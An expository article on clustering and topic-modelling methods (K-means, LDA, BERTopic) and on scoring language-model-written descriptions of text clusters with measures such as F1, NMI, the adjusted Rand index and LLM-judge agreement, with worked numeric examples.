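# Natural-language descriptions of data clusters, compared with K-means and topic models

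## What clustering and topic models produce, and why it is hard to read

Text clustering sorts a collection of texts into groups of similar items without anyone defining the groups in advance. Topic modelling, a related method, looks for themes that recur across a collection and estimates how much of each theme every document contains. Social scientists use such methods on speeches and bills, companies on customer reviews, and AI developers on the questions people ask chatbots. The output is mostly numbers, so to learn what a group is about, a person has to look at a list of words or read a sample of the texts, then name what they seem to share.

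### Embeddings and K-means

Many current clustering methods start from embeddings. An embedding is a vector, an ordered list of often several hundred numbers, that a neural network computes from a text. *BERTopic* (Grootendorst, 2022) assumes that texts with similar meanings have vectors that are close together. For example, "My card was declined" and "the payment didn't go through" have no words in common, but a good embedding model gives them nearby vectors.

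K-means divides the embeddings into K clusters, where the user chooses K. Each cluster has a centroid, the average of the embeddings in it, and the aim is to make the sum of squared distances between texts and their centroids as small as possible:

$$\min_{C_1,\dots,C_K}\ \sum_{j=1}^{K}\ \sum_{i\in C_j}\lVert x_i-\mu_j\rVert^2,\qquad \mu_j=\frac{1}{|C_j|}\sum_{i\in C_j}x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the embedding of text $i$, $C_j$ is the set of texts in cluster $j$, and $\mu_j$ is that cluster's centroid. The usual procedure, Lloyd's algorithm, alternates between two steps, which Diaz-Rodriguez (2025), in *Summaries as Centroids for Interpretable and Scalable Text Clustering*, sets out:

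1. Assign every text to its nearest centroid.
2. Move each centroid to the average of the texts now assigned to it.

Neither step can increase the sum of squares, so the procedure eventually stops, but it can stop at a poor division. For example, suppose K = 2 and the data are four points at the corners of a rectangle four units wide and one unit high. The best division puts the two left corners in one cluster and the two right corners in the other, giving a sum of squares of 1. But if the starting centroids are at the midpoints of the top and bottom edges, every corner is already nearest to the centroid on its own edge, so nothing moves and the sum stays at 16. Practitioners therefore run K-means from several sets of starting centroids and keep the best result, or use k-means++, which tends to pick starting centroids far apart. These precautions help but don't guarantee the best division.

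K-means gives the user a cluster number for each text and K centroids. A centroid is as unreadable as the embeddings it averages, and there may be no text at that position. So people usually add a second step and extract the words that distinguish each cluster. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this for a set of mathematics problems in *Explaining Datasets in Words*, to contrast with their own method. They ran K-means on the embeddings, fitted a regression that predicts from single words whether a problem is in the cluster, and kept the words with the largest positive weights. The words for one cluster were "asy, draw, axis, operatorname, tabular". Most of these are fragments of typesetting and drawing code. They show something about how the problems are written in a source file, but a reader can only guess which branch of mathematics the problems belong to.

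### Topic models: LDA and BERTopic

Topic models seem to promise more, because words are part of the model itself. The classic example is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which Blei, Ng and Jordan (2003), in *Latent Dirichlet Allocation*, built on a story about how documents come into being. In LDA a topic is a probability distribution over the whole vocabulary. A topic about schools gives "teacher" a high probability and "opera" a low one. To produce a document, the story goes:

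1. Choose a length of N words.
2. Draw the document's mix of topics, say 70% arts and 30% budgets, from a Dirichlet distribution (one whose draws are sets of proportions that add up to one).
3. For each of the N positions, draw a topic according to that mix, and then draw a word from that topic.

If $\theta$ is the mix of topics and $\beta$ holds the word probabilities, the chance of a word $w$ at any position is

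$$p(w\mid\theta,\beta)=\sum_z p(w\mid z,\beta)\,p(z\mid\theta)$$

where the sum runs over the topics $z$. Suppose "million" has probability 0.001 under arts and 0.02 under budgets. In the document just described its probability is 0.7 × 0.001 + 0.3 × 0.02, or 0.0067.

People don't write documents this way, and Blei and colleagues claim no deeper meaning for their topics. The story is useful because an algorithm can work backwards from the documents to estimate which topics, and which mix of them in each document, would make the observed words probable. LDA differs from K-means on embeddings in two ways. It allows a document to contain several topics, whereas K-means puts each text in exactly one cluster. It also ignores word order (the "bag of words" assumption), so it can scatter the words of a single name, such as "William Randolph Hearst Foundation", over several topics.

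Blei and colleagues fitted 100 topics to 16,000 newswire articles and printed the fifteen most probable words for four of them. They chose the headings "Arts", "Budgets", "Children" and "Education" themselves. The "Education" list opens with school, students, schools, education and teachers, but further down it includes Haiti and the names of two Haitian presidents of the late 1980s, Manigat and Namphy. The heading fits only if the reader ignores these words.

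BERTopic, a widely used program, combines clustering of embeddings with word lists. It embeds each document and then compresses the embeddings into fewer dimensions, because in very high dimensions the nearest and the farthest neighbour of a point are almost equally distant. A clustering algorithm called HDBSCAN looks for dense regions in the compressed space and leaves stray documents out as outliers. Only then does BERTopic turn to words. It joins all the documents of a cluster into one long text and gives each word $t$ in cluster $c$ the weight

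$$W_{t,c}=tf_{t,c}\cdot\log\left(1+\frac{A}{tf_t}\right)$$

where $tf_{t,c}$ counts the word in that cluster, $tf_t$ counts it in all clusters together, and $A$ is the average number of words per cluster. With $A$ = 10,000, a word that occurs 50 times in the cluster and 60 times overall scores about 256. A word that occurs 100 times in the cluster but 20,000 times overall scores about 41. Grootendorst preferred this to the older habit of listing the words whose embeddings lie nearest the centroid, since a cluster need not be a neat ball around its centre.

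In an example from BERTopic's documentation, the largest topic in a collection of newsgroup messages contains 693 messages and is named "49_windows_drive_dos_file". The topic has ten weighted words, which range from "windows" at 0.0062 to "pc" at 0.0030 and include "mac" and "email". They are fairly easy to read as personal computing. The outliers form a group more than six times as large, with 4,630 messages, and its automatic name is "-1_can_your_will_any".

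Word lists are still the convention, even when a method doesn't need them. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, Girrbach and Akata (2026) build topics from an embedding's internal features, then train an extra component to give each feature a distribution over words, so that people can inspect it and standard scores can be applied.

### How well people read the lists

Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, tested directly whether topics make sense to people. In their main task, word intrusion, they took the five most probable words of a topic and added an intruder, a word that is improbable in that topic but probable in another. They shuffled the six words and asked people which one didn't belong. In "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", nearly everyone picks "apple". If the five topic words have nothing in common, people can only guess, and a guess is right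 one time in six.

"Reading Tea Leaves" compared LDA with its predecessor, probabilistic latent semantic indexing (pLSI), and with the correlated topic model (CTM), which allows for topics that tend to occur together. Each was fitted with 50, 100 and 150 topics on both 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles, for 18 models in total. Eight crowdsourced workers on Mechanical Turk completed each set of ten puzzles. One *Times* topic had the top words "committee, legislation, proposal, republican, taxis". Seven of the eight workers chose "taxis" as the intruder, the word that didn't belong, although the model had ranked it among the topic's top words.

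The experimenters also measured fit in the usual way, by holding back a fifth of the documents and checking how well each model predicted the words in them. CTM ranked the words that actually occurred higher than the other models did in five of the six combinations of collection and topic number, and it had the best likelihood in three. On Wikipedia with 150 topics, its average log likelihood per word was −7.39, against −7.43 for LDA and −7.44 for pLSI (closer to zero is better). Yet people found CTM's topics the hardest of the three to understand, and LDA's usually the easiest. Across the fitted models, people tended to do worse on the puzzles when the model predicted better.

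In a second task, workers saw the title and opening sentences of an article with four topics, each shown as eight words, and had to find the one that the model had *not* linked to the article. LDA and pLSI again generally did better than CTM. Difficulty varied a good deal with the article's subject. The task was easy for "Lindy Hop", a dance, and hard for "Book", which touches on history, science and commerce.

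The evidence for the downward trend is limited. For each model and collection, it comes from only three settings for the number of topics. Chang and colleagues also suspected that the word puzzle put CTM at a disadvantage, because the intruder might come from a closely related topic and so not look out of place. They had removed all proper nouns beforehand, because early trials required too much encyclopaedic knowledge from the workers, and this would have taken names like Manigat out of the lists. Still, the experiment is good evidence that predictive fit does not guarantee readable topics.

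Puzzles with human workers cost money, so developers turned to automatic substitutes. A common one, normalised pointwise mutual information, measures whether a topic's top words occur together more often than chance would predict, on a scale from −1 to 1. Grootendorst reported scores of 0.166 for BERTopic and 0.058 for LDA on the newsgroup collection, but warned that such scores are only an indication. Hoyle, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2025) argue in *PROXANN* that these scores track human judgement poorly and exaggerate the differences between topics. In their own study with human readers, LDA did at least as well as BERTopic.

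In the same study, each participant saw 15 keywords and seven documents for one topic and wrote a label for it. For a topic from US legislation whose keywords began "act consumer credit employee card", three people wrote "Individual Protection Laws", "Labor Laws and Protections" and "Proposed employee protections". None of these labels mentions credit, and although they overlap, a researcher who counted bills under the first might get a rather different number from one who used the third.

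### Labels before language models

Attempts to name clusters automatically predate language models. The simplest method picks terms that distinguish a cluster from the others. Stanford NLP's textbook page *Cluster labeling* recommends a statistical test of how strongly a term is associated with the cluster, plus a penalty for rare terms, because a word from two unusual documents can distinguish a cluster perfectly without representing it.

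When clusters sit inside larger clusters, a good label must also distinguish the smaller cluster from its parent. Treeratpituk and Callan (2006) scored candidate labels using information from the cluster, its parent and the whole collection, and kept only those that scored above a threshold learned from examples. On the Open Directory Project, a website catalogue that human editors maintained, the resulting labels resembled the editors' labels.

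Both approaches depend on terms found in the collection. Carmel, Roitman and Zwerdling (2009), in *Enhancing cluster labeling using wikipedia*, added candidate labels from Wikipedia, scored every candidate in several independent ways and recommended the best. The Wikipedia labels matched human-written labels much more often than important terms from the texts did. This makes sense because an encyclopaedia names many general subjects, and texts often discuss a subject without naming it. But an encyclopaedia is a poor source for a label like "asks for help debugging code", which describes what a writer is doing rather than naming a subject.

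### Predicates, denotations and F1

A phrase like that is a predicate, a description that is true or false of a single text. Zhong and colleagues use the example "discusses the U.S. Election". Its denotation is a function that takes a text and returns 1 if the predicate is true of it and 0 if not. For the question "Is Georgia a swinging state this year?" the denotation is 1, even though the word "election" never appears. For "I love soccer" it is 0, while the denotation of "is sports-related" for the same sentence is 1. In symbols, a predicate $\phi$ has a denotation

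$$[\![\phi]\!]: X\to\{0,1\}$$

where $X$ is the set of texts. In practice a program gets these values by putting the predicate and the text to a language model and asking whether the one is true of the other. They therefore depend on the model as well as on the wording, and a model that misses the point about Georgia returns a 0.

A predicate picks out a set of texts, which we can compare with the correct set if we already know it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 news stories are about politics, and a learned predicate is true of 80 stories, 60 of them about politics.

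- Precision is the share of the selected texts that are right: 60 of 80, or 0.75.
- Recall is the share of the right texts that the predicate selects: 60 of 100, or 0.60.
- The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, here about 0.67:

$$F_1=\frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

The harmonic mean is low when either precision or recall is low. "Is a piece of writing" is true of all 1,000 stories, so its recall is 1 and its precision is 0.1. An ordinary average would give this useless predicate 0.55, but its F1 score is 0.18. A K-means cluster also picks out a set of texts, so it can have an F1 score even without a description.

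A description can either label a finished cluster or define which texts belong to it. In the first case, a language model describes a cluster that K-means or a topic model has already produced, and the description does not change which texts are in it. If K-means has grouped a dozen recipes with requests for help with code, the recipes stay in the cluster even though the description "asks for help debugging code" is wrong about them. In the second case, a text belongs only if the description is true of it, so the recipes are excluded. The quality of the clusters then depends on the wording of the description and on the model that checks texts against it.

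## How a description is scored against a reference

To test a description, researchers need texts whose right grouping they already know. They usually take a collection that people have sorted into categories, withhold the categories, ask a method for the same number of clusters and compare. For their clustering tests, Zhong and colleagues took 2,048 texts from each of five collections: AG News (4 categories), DBPedia, a set of encyclopaedia articles (14), the *New York Times* (9), US bills (21) and Wikipedia (15). Each category has a reference description, for example "has a topic of sports". Scoring takes three steps:

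1. Pair each learned predicate with one reference predicate.
2. Compute the F1 score for each pair, from the texts that each of the two picks out.
3. Ask GPT-4 how close the two descriptions in each pair are in meaning.

The averages over all pairs are the method's two scores.

### Pairing the predicates

A method returns its clusters in no particular order, so someone has to decide which learned predicate to compare with which reference. Zhong and colleagues count the overlap, the number of texts for which both predicates are true, and look for the one-to-one pairing with the largest total overlap. Suppose there are two of each, with these overlaps:

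| | Reference A | Reference B |
|---|---|---|
| Learned 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Learned 2 | 4 | 0 |

The best pairing matches Learned 1 with B and Learned 2 with A, for a total overlap of 4 + 4 = 8. Choosing the largest overlap first would pair Learned 1 with A and leave Learned 2 with B, where the overlap is 0, for a total of only 5. With 14 categories there are about 87 billion possible pairings. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard procedure for assignment problems, finds the best one without trying them all.

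Overlap doesn't account for a cluster's size, so the description "is a piece of writing" would overlap fully with every category. The F1 score in the next step corrects for this.

### F1 on the texts

Suppose the reference is true of 4 texts, the learned predicate is true of 5, and they have 3 in common. Precision is 3/5, recall is 3/4, and F1 is 0.67. A quicker way to get the same number is to divide twice the overlap by the sum of the two sizes:

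$$F_1=\frac{2\times 3}{4+5}\approx 0.67$$

The score is 1 only if the two sets of texts are identical. The final score is an unweighted average over pairs, so a category with 50 texts counts as much as one with 500.

### Surface similarity

F1 depends only on which texts satisfy a predicate. To compare the wording, Zhong and colleagues use a surface score: they give GPT-4 the description and the reference and ask whether the two are similar in meaning (1), related (0.5) or irrelevant (0). For example, "is about sports" and "has a topic of sports" are similar in meaning. K-means and topic models get no surface score because they don't produce descriptions.

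The two scores often disagree, as these results from DBPedia show. The descriptions are abbreviated, so "film" stands for "has a topic of film".

| Reference | Learned predicate | Surface similarity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| school | schools | 1 | 0.97 |
| film | film | 1 | 0.91 |
| athlete | sports | 0.5 | 0.98 |
| politics | a political figure | 0.5 | 0.96 |
| plant | a specific species of plant or animal | 0.5 | 0.68 |
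| animal | a specific species of plant or animal | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| artist | music | 0.5 | 0.37 |

"A political figure" and "music" both get 0.5 for wording, but only the first picks out almost exactly the right articles. "Music" is true of 12% of the articles, while the artist category contains 7%. Given its F1 of 0.37, "music" covers about half of the artist category, and only about 30% of the articles it covers are in that category. Many of the others are probably about albums, which are a separate category in DBPedia.

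The half mark for "a political figure" is arguably unfair. *Goal-Driven Explainable Clustering via Language Descriptions* (Wang, Shang and Zhong, 2023) lists the same DBPedia category as "Office Holder", which the learned phrase describes better than "politics" does. But GPT-4 scores the phrase by comparing it with the word "politics", without seeing any articles.

F1 can also be low when a description means the same as its reference. When Wang and colleagues clustered *New York Times* articles by location, the learned description "has a location of the United States" had an F1 score of 0.48 against the reference "has a location of america". Another description differed from its reference only in the capital letter in "Iraq", and scored 0.63.

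### When one predicate can serve twice

In the DBPedia table, "a specific species of plant or animal" appears twice because Zhong and colleagues matched each reference to the learned predicate with the highest F1, even if that predicate was already matched to another reference. This rule is looser than the one-to-one pairing. The predicate is true of 14% of the articles, and plants and animals make up 7% each. If it picked out exactly the plants and animals, precision for either category would be 0.5, recall would be 1 and F1 would be 0.67. The actual F1 scores are 0.68 and 0.65 (the percentages are rounded), so nearly all of the loss comes from merging the two categories.

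Under one-to-one pairing, only one of the two categories could have had this predicate, and the other would have had to take a leftover one. Wang and colleagues used one-to-one pairing on DBPedia, and in one run animals were paired with "has a topic of lakes" (F1 of 0.03) and artists with "has a topic of rivers" (F1 of 0). These predicates are clearly not attempts to describe animals or artists. The average F1 over all 14 pairs in that run is 0.70, and it would be 0.81 without these two.

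The looser rule is necessary for time series and classification. For these tasks, Zhong and colleagues built collections from *New York Times* articles, some in English and some translated into Spanish, French or German. An article that is not in English, German or Spanish must be in French, so three language predicates carry all the information that four would. Zhong and colleagues therefore learn fewer predicates than there are references, and a one-to-one pairing would leave some references unmatched.

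Even the looser rule does not give such a model a perfect score. Suppose only the language varies and the three learned predicates are exactly right for English, German and Spanish. None of them is true of a French article, so French scores 0 and the average over the four languages is 0.75, even though the three predicates are enough to tell all four languages apart. The rule is also too lenient, because a duplicate or meaningless predicate doesn't lower the score as long as some other predicate fits each reference.

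### Accuracy, purity, mutual information and the Rand index

Four other scores are common in papers on clustering. Each compares the learned clusters $C_j$ with the reference categories $L_l$ for a collection of $N$ texts.

Clustering accuracy uses the same one-to-one pairing as above and gives the share of all texts that fall in the category paired with their cluster:

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{1}{N}\max_{\pi}\sum_j |C_j\cap L_{\pi(j)}|$$

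where $\pi$ runs over the possible pairings. Purity drops the pairing and lets each cluster count its most common category:

$$\text{purity}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_j \max_l |C_j\cap L_l|$$

Normalised mutual information (NMI) measures how much a text's cluster tells us about its category. In its usual form it is

$$\text{NMI}=\frac{2\,I(C;L)}{H(C)+H(L)}$$

where $H$ is entropy, the uncertainty about which cluster or category a text is in, and $I$ is the amount by which knowing the one reduces uncertainty about the other.

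The adjusted Rand index (ARI) looks at pairs of texts. Let $P$ be the number of pairs that share both a cluster and a category, $A$ the number that share a category, and $B$ the number that share a cluster. By chance alone we would expect $E = AB/\binom{N}{2}$ pairs to share both, and the index subtracts this:

$$\text{ARI}=\frac{P-E}{\tfrac12(A+B)-E}$$

It is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for random ones.

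Take 1,000 texts in four equal categories, and four imperfect ways of clustering them:

| Clusters | Accuracy | Purity | NMI | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in one cluster | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Categories merged in pairs (2 clusters) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Each category split in half (8 clusters) | 0.50 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Every text in its own cluster | 0.004 | 1 | 0.33 | 0 |

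Purity is the easiest to inflate, because it reaches 1 with enough clusters. NMI also tends to favour many small clusters, and gives 0.33 even when every text is in its own cluster. Accuracy is less prone to this, but it is misleading when one category is much larger than the others. If 900 of 1,000 texts are about sport, putting all of them in one cluster gives an accuracy of 0.90.

The adjusted Rand index is 0 for both of the trivial answers in the table. But the number of pairs of texts in a category grows with the square of the category's size, so large categories dominate the score. Suppose one category has 900 texts and ten others have 10 each. A method that finds the large category and puts the other hundred texts in a single cluster scores 0.97, although it doesn't separate the ten small categories.

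None of the four scores depends directly on the wording of a description. If K-means forms the clusters and a language model labels them, replacing every label with "miscellaneous" would leave all four scores unchanged. If the descriptions define the clusters, their wording affects the scores only by changing which texts end up in each cluster. The same is true of F1, so Zhong and colleagues need a separate score for wording.

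### Is the reference the right answer?

All of these scores assume that the reference categories are the only correct way to divide the collection, but there are often several. Wang and colleagues used *New York Times* articles that are labeled by both topic and location. They also had a language model write 1,024 texts that vary in topic, language and style, with four options for each, and ran LDA on them to get four clusters. Judged only against the four topics, LDA would seem to have found nothing, since its clusters had an F1 of 0.28 and random clusters would get 0.27. But the same clusters had an F1 of 0.83 against the four languages, because LDA groups texts that use the same words.

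Wang and colleagues tell their method the goal of the clustering, such as "clustering by language", and score the result against the reference for that goal. This fairly tests whether a method follows instructions. It does not help much with a method that takes no instructions, whose low score may mean only that it divided the data differently.

A text can also fit two categories. Wang and colleagues give the example of a news story about Germany and the United States agreeing to build a new American embassy on an empty lot. The story both "is related to real estate development" and "is related to international politics". They think the second description is more appropriate, and most readers would probably agree, but a benchmark with one label per text counts the first as wrong.

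A description also loses points when the assigner, the language model that decides which texts each description fits, makes a mistake. Wang and colleagues measured this on DBPedia by giving their assigner, Google's Flan-T5, the correct description of each category. It accepted 99% of the articles about athletes but only 35% of those about buildings, 28% of those about written works and 26% of those about artists. It rarely accepted an article from the wrong category, but even with no such errors, the correct description of the artist category would get an F1 of only 0.41.

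Zhong and colleagues used a version of the same model on the same collection, where "music" scored 0.37 as a description of artists. The comparison is rough because each team drew its own samples, but it suggests that a perfect description might not have scored much higher, and that some of the low F1 scores in these two papers reflect a weak assigner. One way to reduce this problem is the final step that Wang and colleagues added, in which a model is given all the chosen descriptions together and picks the best one for each text. An article that the assigner rejected can then still reach the right cluster.

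Newer assigners seem to be better. In *Reasoning-Based Refinement of Unsupervised Text Clusters with LLMs* (2026), two experts checked the themes that language models had assigned to 500 posts from X and 500 from Bluesky. About 90% of the themes assigned to Bluesky posts matched the posts. The experts agreed well with each other, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). But they checked only whether the assigned themes were suitable, and this kind of check would not reveal Flan-T5's main fault, which was missing texts that it should have accepted.

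Some categories are sensible but coarser than the reference. In the run where the animals were left with "lakes", the method had also produced a "biology" cluster, which the pairing matched to the plants. Wang and colleagues say that this cluster merged plants and animals, and they call the mistake benign. It might well be for someone exploring a collection. But the number of clusters was fixed at 14, so merging two categories left an extra cluster for splitting another. The method used three clusters for mountains, rivers and lakes, which all belong to DBPedia's single category of natural places. The 14 clusters are therefore worse than the reference as an overview of the whole collection, and a user who wanted one could reasonably object to having three clusters for landscape and none just for animals.

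Descriptions that are too narrow also lose points. In the *New York Times* collection, the description "has a topic of climate change" scored an F1 of 0.28 against its matched reference, "has a topic of science". This looks more like a real failure, since most science reporting isn't about climate change.

### How well automatic scores of wording agree with people

Surface similarity relies on GPT-4 rating a pair of descriptions roughly as a person would. *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports the closest test of this, using images. A program described how one set of images differs from another, and GPT-4 compared each answer with a reference, scoring it 0, 0.5 or 1. Four people rated 200 of the same answers. GPT-4's scores had a correlation of 0.80 with the average human rating, where 1 would be perfect. The correlation was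 0.62 for GPT-3.5 and 0.50 for ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order.

This is encouraging, but it only partly carries over because the instructions were different. Dunlap and colleagues told GPT-4 to give the middle score to an answer that was broader or narrower than the reference, such as "animals in the snow" for "dogs in the snow", while Zhong and colleagues use that score for anything "related". The descriptions in Dunlap and colleagues' test were also short and about visible things, and comparing "dogs" with "animals" is probably easier than comparing two accounts of what a writer is trying to do.

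Comparing embeddings takes less computation. BERTScore, a common measure, computes an embedding for each word or piece of a word in its context, matches the pieces in one text with the most similar pieces in the other, and combines these similarities into precision, recall and F1. *A document processing pipeline for the construction of a dataset* (2025) uses it to evaluate topic labels for judgments of the Italian Supreme Court, on the grounds that it recognises synonyms and agrees with people better than word-counting measures do. But on the image descriptions, its correlation with human ratings was 0.27, about half that of ROUGE-L. One likely reason is that the descriptions were short and often differed in a single important word. For example, "men wearing suits" and "men wearing tuxedos" have very similar embeddings, but the correct answer in that test depended on the difference between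 them.

BERTScore also tends to give everything a high mark. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Much Structure Do LLMs Need?*, collected 100 published reviews in which researchers had grouped the papers of a field into clusters and described each one. They had language models write descriptions for the same fields and paired these one-to-one with the human descriptions. All six of their procedures scored above 0.8, including one in which the model saw only the search query and none of the papers. Two human evaluators compared a small sample and did notice the difference: they marked that procedure down for inventing references. (The same narrow range appears with other kinds of text. In *What Comes Next?* (2026), which tests story generation, BERTScore put 32 systems between 8.0 and 9.1 out of 10, while language-model judges spread them from 3.3 to 9.4.)

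Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez also used the adjusted Rand index to score the wording of descriptions. They assigned each paper to the description with the most similar embedding, then compared the resulting groups with clusters that an algorithm had formed from the papers' shared references. Descriptions by a model that had seen those clusters had a median index of 0.18. The human descriptions had 0.05, about the same as those by the model that had seen no papers. This doesn't show that the human descriptions were bad, because the reviewers had written about their own clusters, while the test used new clusters from a reconstructed collection that they hadn't seen. It does show that a text can closely resemble a human description and still be of little use for sorting papers.

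Results for language-model judges since 2025 are mixed. For *Pruning the Paradox* (2025), one author checked 100 short descriptions against their concept labels. The language models' verdicts agreed with the author's at a kappa above 0.8, which is high but rests on one person who was involved in the work. *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (2025) reports only moderate agreement between models and people on whether summaries of themes match the underlying texts. The models agreed with each other more than with the human raters, and they sometimes rated a theme completely aligned when a person had rated it only partly aligned. If surface similarity has the same bias, its scores are somewhat too high, and checking with a second language model would not necessarily reveal it.

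How well judges agree with people also depends on how clear the categories are. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) sorts the steps of language models' written reasoning into categories and uses judges to grade the quality of those categories. The judges' agreement with people, measured by kappa, was only 0.45 to 0.52 overall but 0.80 on well-defined categories.

In the same work, one person read examples from 15 clusters and wrote a title and description for each without seeing the language model's. Eight of the labels matched exactly, six matched partly and one did not match, which would average 0.73 on Zhong and colleagues' scale. Some of the partial matches differ in emphasis. For one cluster, the person wrote "Calculate physical properties" and the model wrote "Applying Known Formulas". Either could be a good label, depending on whether the reader wants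 to know what the step is about or what kind of reasoning it uses.

Descriptions written by people don't always match the reference either. Dunlap and colleagues asked annotators to look at pairs of image sets and write down the differences they saw, then showed them the reference. The annotators accepted 96% of the references as correct, but only 76% matched something they had written.

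## Describing clusters after K-means or a topic model has formed them

The simplest way to get descriptions is to let K-means or BERTopic form the clusters as usual and then have a language model describe each one. Cuervo, Seto and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs*, did this to find out which subjects are missing from recorded speech. They were adapting language models to understand spoken questions, and wanted to compare two public collections of speech with the web text that language models usually learn from. They divided texts into 64 clusters by their embeddings and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, describe the clusters. Their procedure has four steps:

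1. Take the texts closest to a cluster's centroid as examples.
2. Take counterexamples from the nearest neighbouring clusters.
3. Show both to the language model and ask for a short title, a description, and rules about which texts belong in the cluster and which don't.
4. Test the descriptions on texts that the model did not see in step 3.

Most of the speech fell into a few clusters, while the web text covered many. Cuervo and colleagues could have seen this from the cluster numbers alone, but they needed the cluster titles to name the subjects that the speech lacks.

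### Choosing what the model reads

A cluster can contain thousands of texts, so the language model is usually given only a sample. Texts near the centroid are typical of the cluster and easy to summarise, but a sample of only these can make the cluster look more uniform than it is, because it leaves out texts near the edge.

Counterexamples help make the model's description suitably general. In an example from Diaz-Rodriguez, a model given no counterexamples summarises three bank customers' requests to block a lost or stolen card as "Questions about using the banking service." This is true of all three messages, but also of nearly everything else that customers ask a bank. If the prompt had also contained questions about exchange rates and declined payments, the model would probably have mentioned the cards.

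Keywords can also show the model what distinguishes a cluster. In *Mapping of Subjective Accounts into Interpreted Clusters (MOSAIC)*, Beauté, Schwartzman and colleagues (2025) studied 862 sentences by visitors to the Dreamachine, an installation that uses light and surround sound to produce unusual experiences. BERTopic grouped the sentences, and the language model Llama 3 labelled each topic from its top 10 to 15 keywords and some short excerpts. When the researchers repeated the labelling, the wording changed slightly, for example from "Imagery" to "Visuals", but the meaning stayed the same.

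This shows that the model is consistent when it reads the same evidence each time, but not that its labels are right or separate the topics well. For example, a sentence about bright moving shapes could apparently go in either "Optical Patterns and Colors" or "Visual Stimulation Responses", which are two of the topics.

When the evidence changes, the label can change a great deal. Khandelwal (2025), in *Using LLM-Based Approaches to Enhance and Automate Topic Labeling*, ran BERTopic once on summaries of 2,225 BBC news articles, then chose up to ten summaries per topic in four different ways and had GPT-3.5 write a label from each selection. One topic got these labels:

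| Summaries in the prompt | Label |
|---|---|
| Those sharing most words with the topic's keywords | Clean Competition Initiative |
| Those most similar to the rest of the topic | Sprinters' Drug Test Dilemma |
| A random ten from the largest subtopic | Doping Bans in Professional Tennis |
| One from each subtopic | Controversial Drug Test Results: Koubek's Appeal |

The topic is evidently drug testing in sport. The first label is too vague, and the other three are too narrow. Khandelwal scored labels by the average similarity between a label's embedding and those of the documents in its topic. By this measure, the best labels for the BBC articles came from the largest subtopic, and the best labels for a collection of newsgroup messages came from the summaries most similar to the rest of the topic. But no readers checked the labels, so it is unclear whether the differences in score matter.

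A cluster's best-known documents do not necessarily represent it well. In *Using language models to label clusters of scientific documents*, Murray, Ni and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's models three kinds of evidence about each cluster of papers: its 12 most distinctive terms, its three most frequent journals, and the titles of the three papers with the most citations for their field. They then left out parts of the evidence and measured how similar the embeddings of the new labels were to those of the originals. Leaving out the journals made little difference (an average similarity of about 0.97). Using only the titles changed the labels most (about 0.92) and produced a greater number of vague labels. The most cited papers were sometimes atypical. In one oncology cluster, cardiology terms were common but did not appear in the titles of the most cited papers.

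A model that describes one cluster at a time also can't know that it has already used a label elsewhere. Murray and colleagues therefore check all the labels together. Their program rejects a label in three cases:

- It has fewer than 3 or more than 50 characters.
- Another cluster has the same label.
- Its embedding is closer to a summary of another cluster's evidence than to a summary of its own.

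The model then writes a new label, with the rejected one in the prompt as an example to avoid. This repeats until every label passes or ten rounds are complete.

### Testing descriptions on held-out texts

In the last step of their procedure, Cuervo and colleagues give the language model a new text, along with the titles and descriptions of all 64 clusters, and have it pick exactly one cluster for the text. It picked the right cluster 56% of the time, compared with 1.6% for random guessing.

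The descriptions contain a lot of information about the clusters. The test is fairly demanding, because the judge has to distinguish each cluster from its closest neighbours as well as from unrelated ones. A label such as "Questions about using the banking service" would do badly if several clusters were about banking.

However, a judge given a list of keywords for each cluster would surely beat 1.6% too. Cuervo and colleagues did not test this, so their result doesn't show whether written descriptions are better than keywords, or by how much.

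We also can't attribute all of the other 44% to poor descriptions. The "right" cluster is the one the clustering algorithm assigned, and the algorithm may have drawn a boundary that means nothing to a reader. Suppose it had taken 32 subjects and cut each of them in half at random. A judge with perfect descriptions of the subjects would have to guess between the two halves, and would score 50%. A score of 56% could therefore come from mediocre descriptions of well-divided clusters, or from clusters divided so badly that even excellent descriptions couldn't tell them apart.

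The average could also hide large differences between clusters. With equal numbers of texts from each cluster, the overall score would still be 56% if the judge classified every text correctly in 32 clusters but only 12% of the texts in the other 32. The procedure also calculates a score for each cluster. These scores are probably more useful than the average, because someone using the descriptions would want to know which group a cluster was in.

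The 56% also doesn't measure how many texts fit their descriptions, because the judge must choose one of the 64 even if the best match is poor. An essay on the history of programming languages might be assigned to "asks for help debugging code" if no other cluster were related to computers. Conversely, a text may fit its own description well but fit another slightly better. Calculating an F1 score would require the judge to decide separately for each description whether it is true of the text.

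The test may also reveal little about whether the rules for what belongs in a cluster work, because the judge's list has no separate place for them. The same model wrote and judged the descriptions, so it might understand its own phrasing better than a human reader would.

The judge's mistakes have little effect on the comparison of speech with web text, because the number of texts in each cluster comes from the clustering. They only make it less certain that a cluster's name describes its contents.

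### Written labels against lists of terms

Murray and colleagues used human readers to compare written labels with lists of terms. They took 15,000 papers from each of four fields, embedded the titles and abstracts, and aimed for about 100 clusters per field. Each cluster had a list of its 12 most distinctive terms and a short label written by a 2024 version of GPT-4o.

In an example from astrophysics, the list begins "Standard model, higgs, lhc, minimal supersymmetric", and the written label is "Particle physics". The word "particle" isn't in the list. A reader who doesn't know that the LHC is a particle collider will understand the label but not the list. The list is more specific, though, and would help a physicist tell this cluster from others in particle physics.

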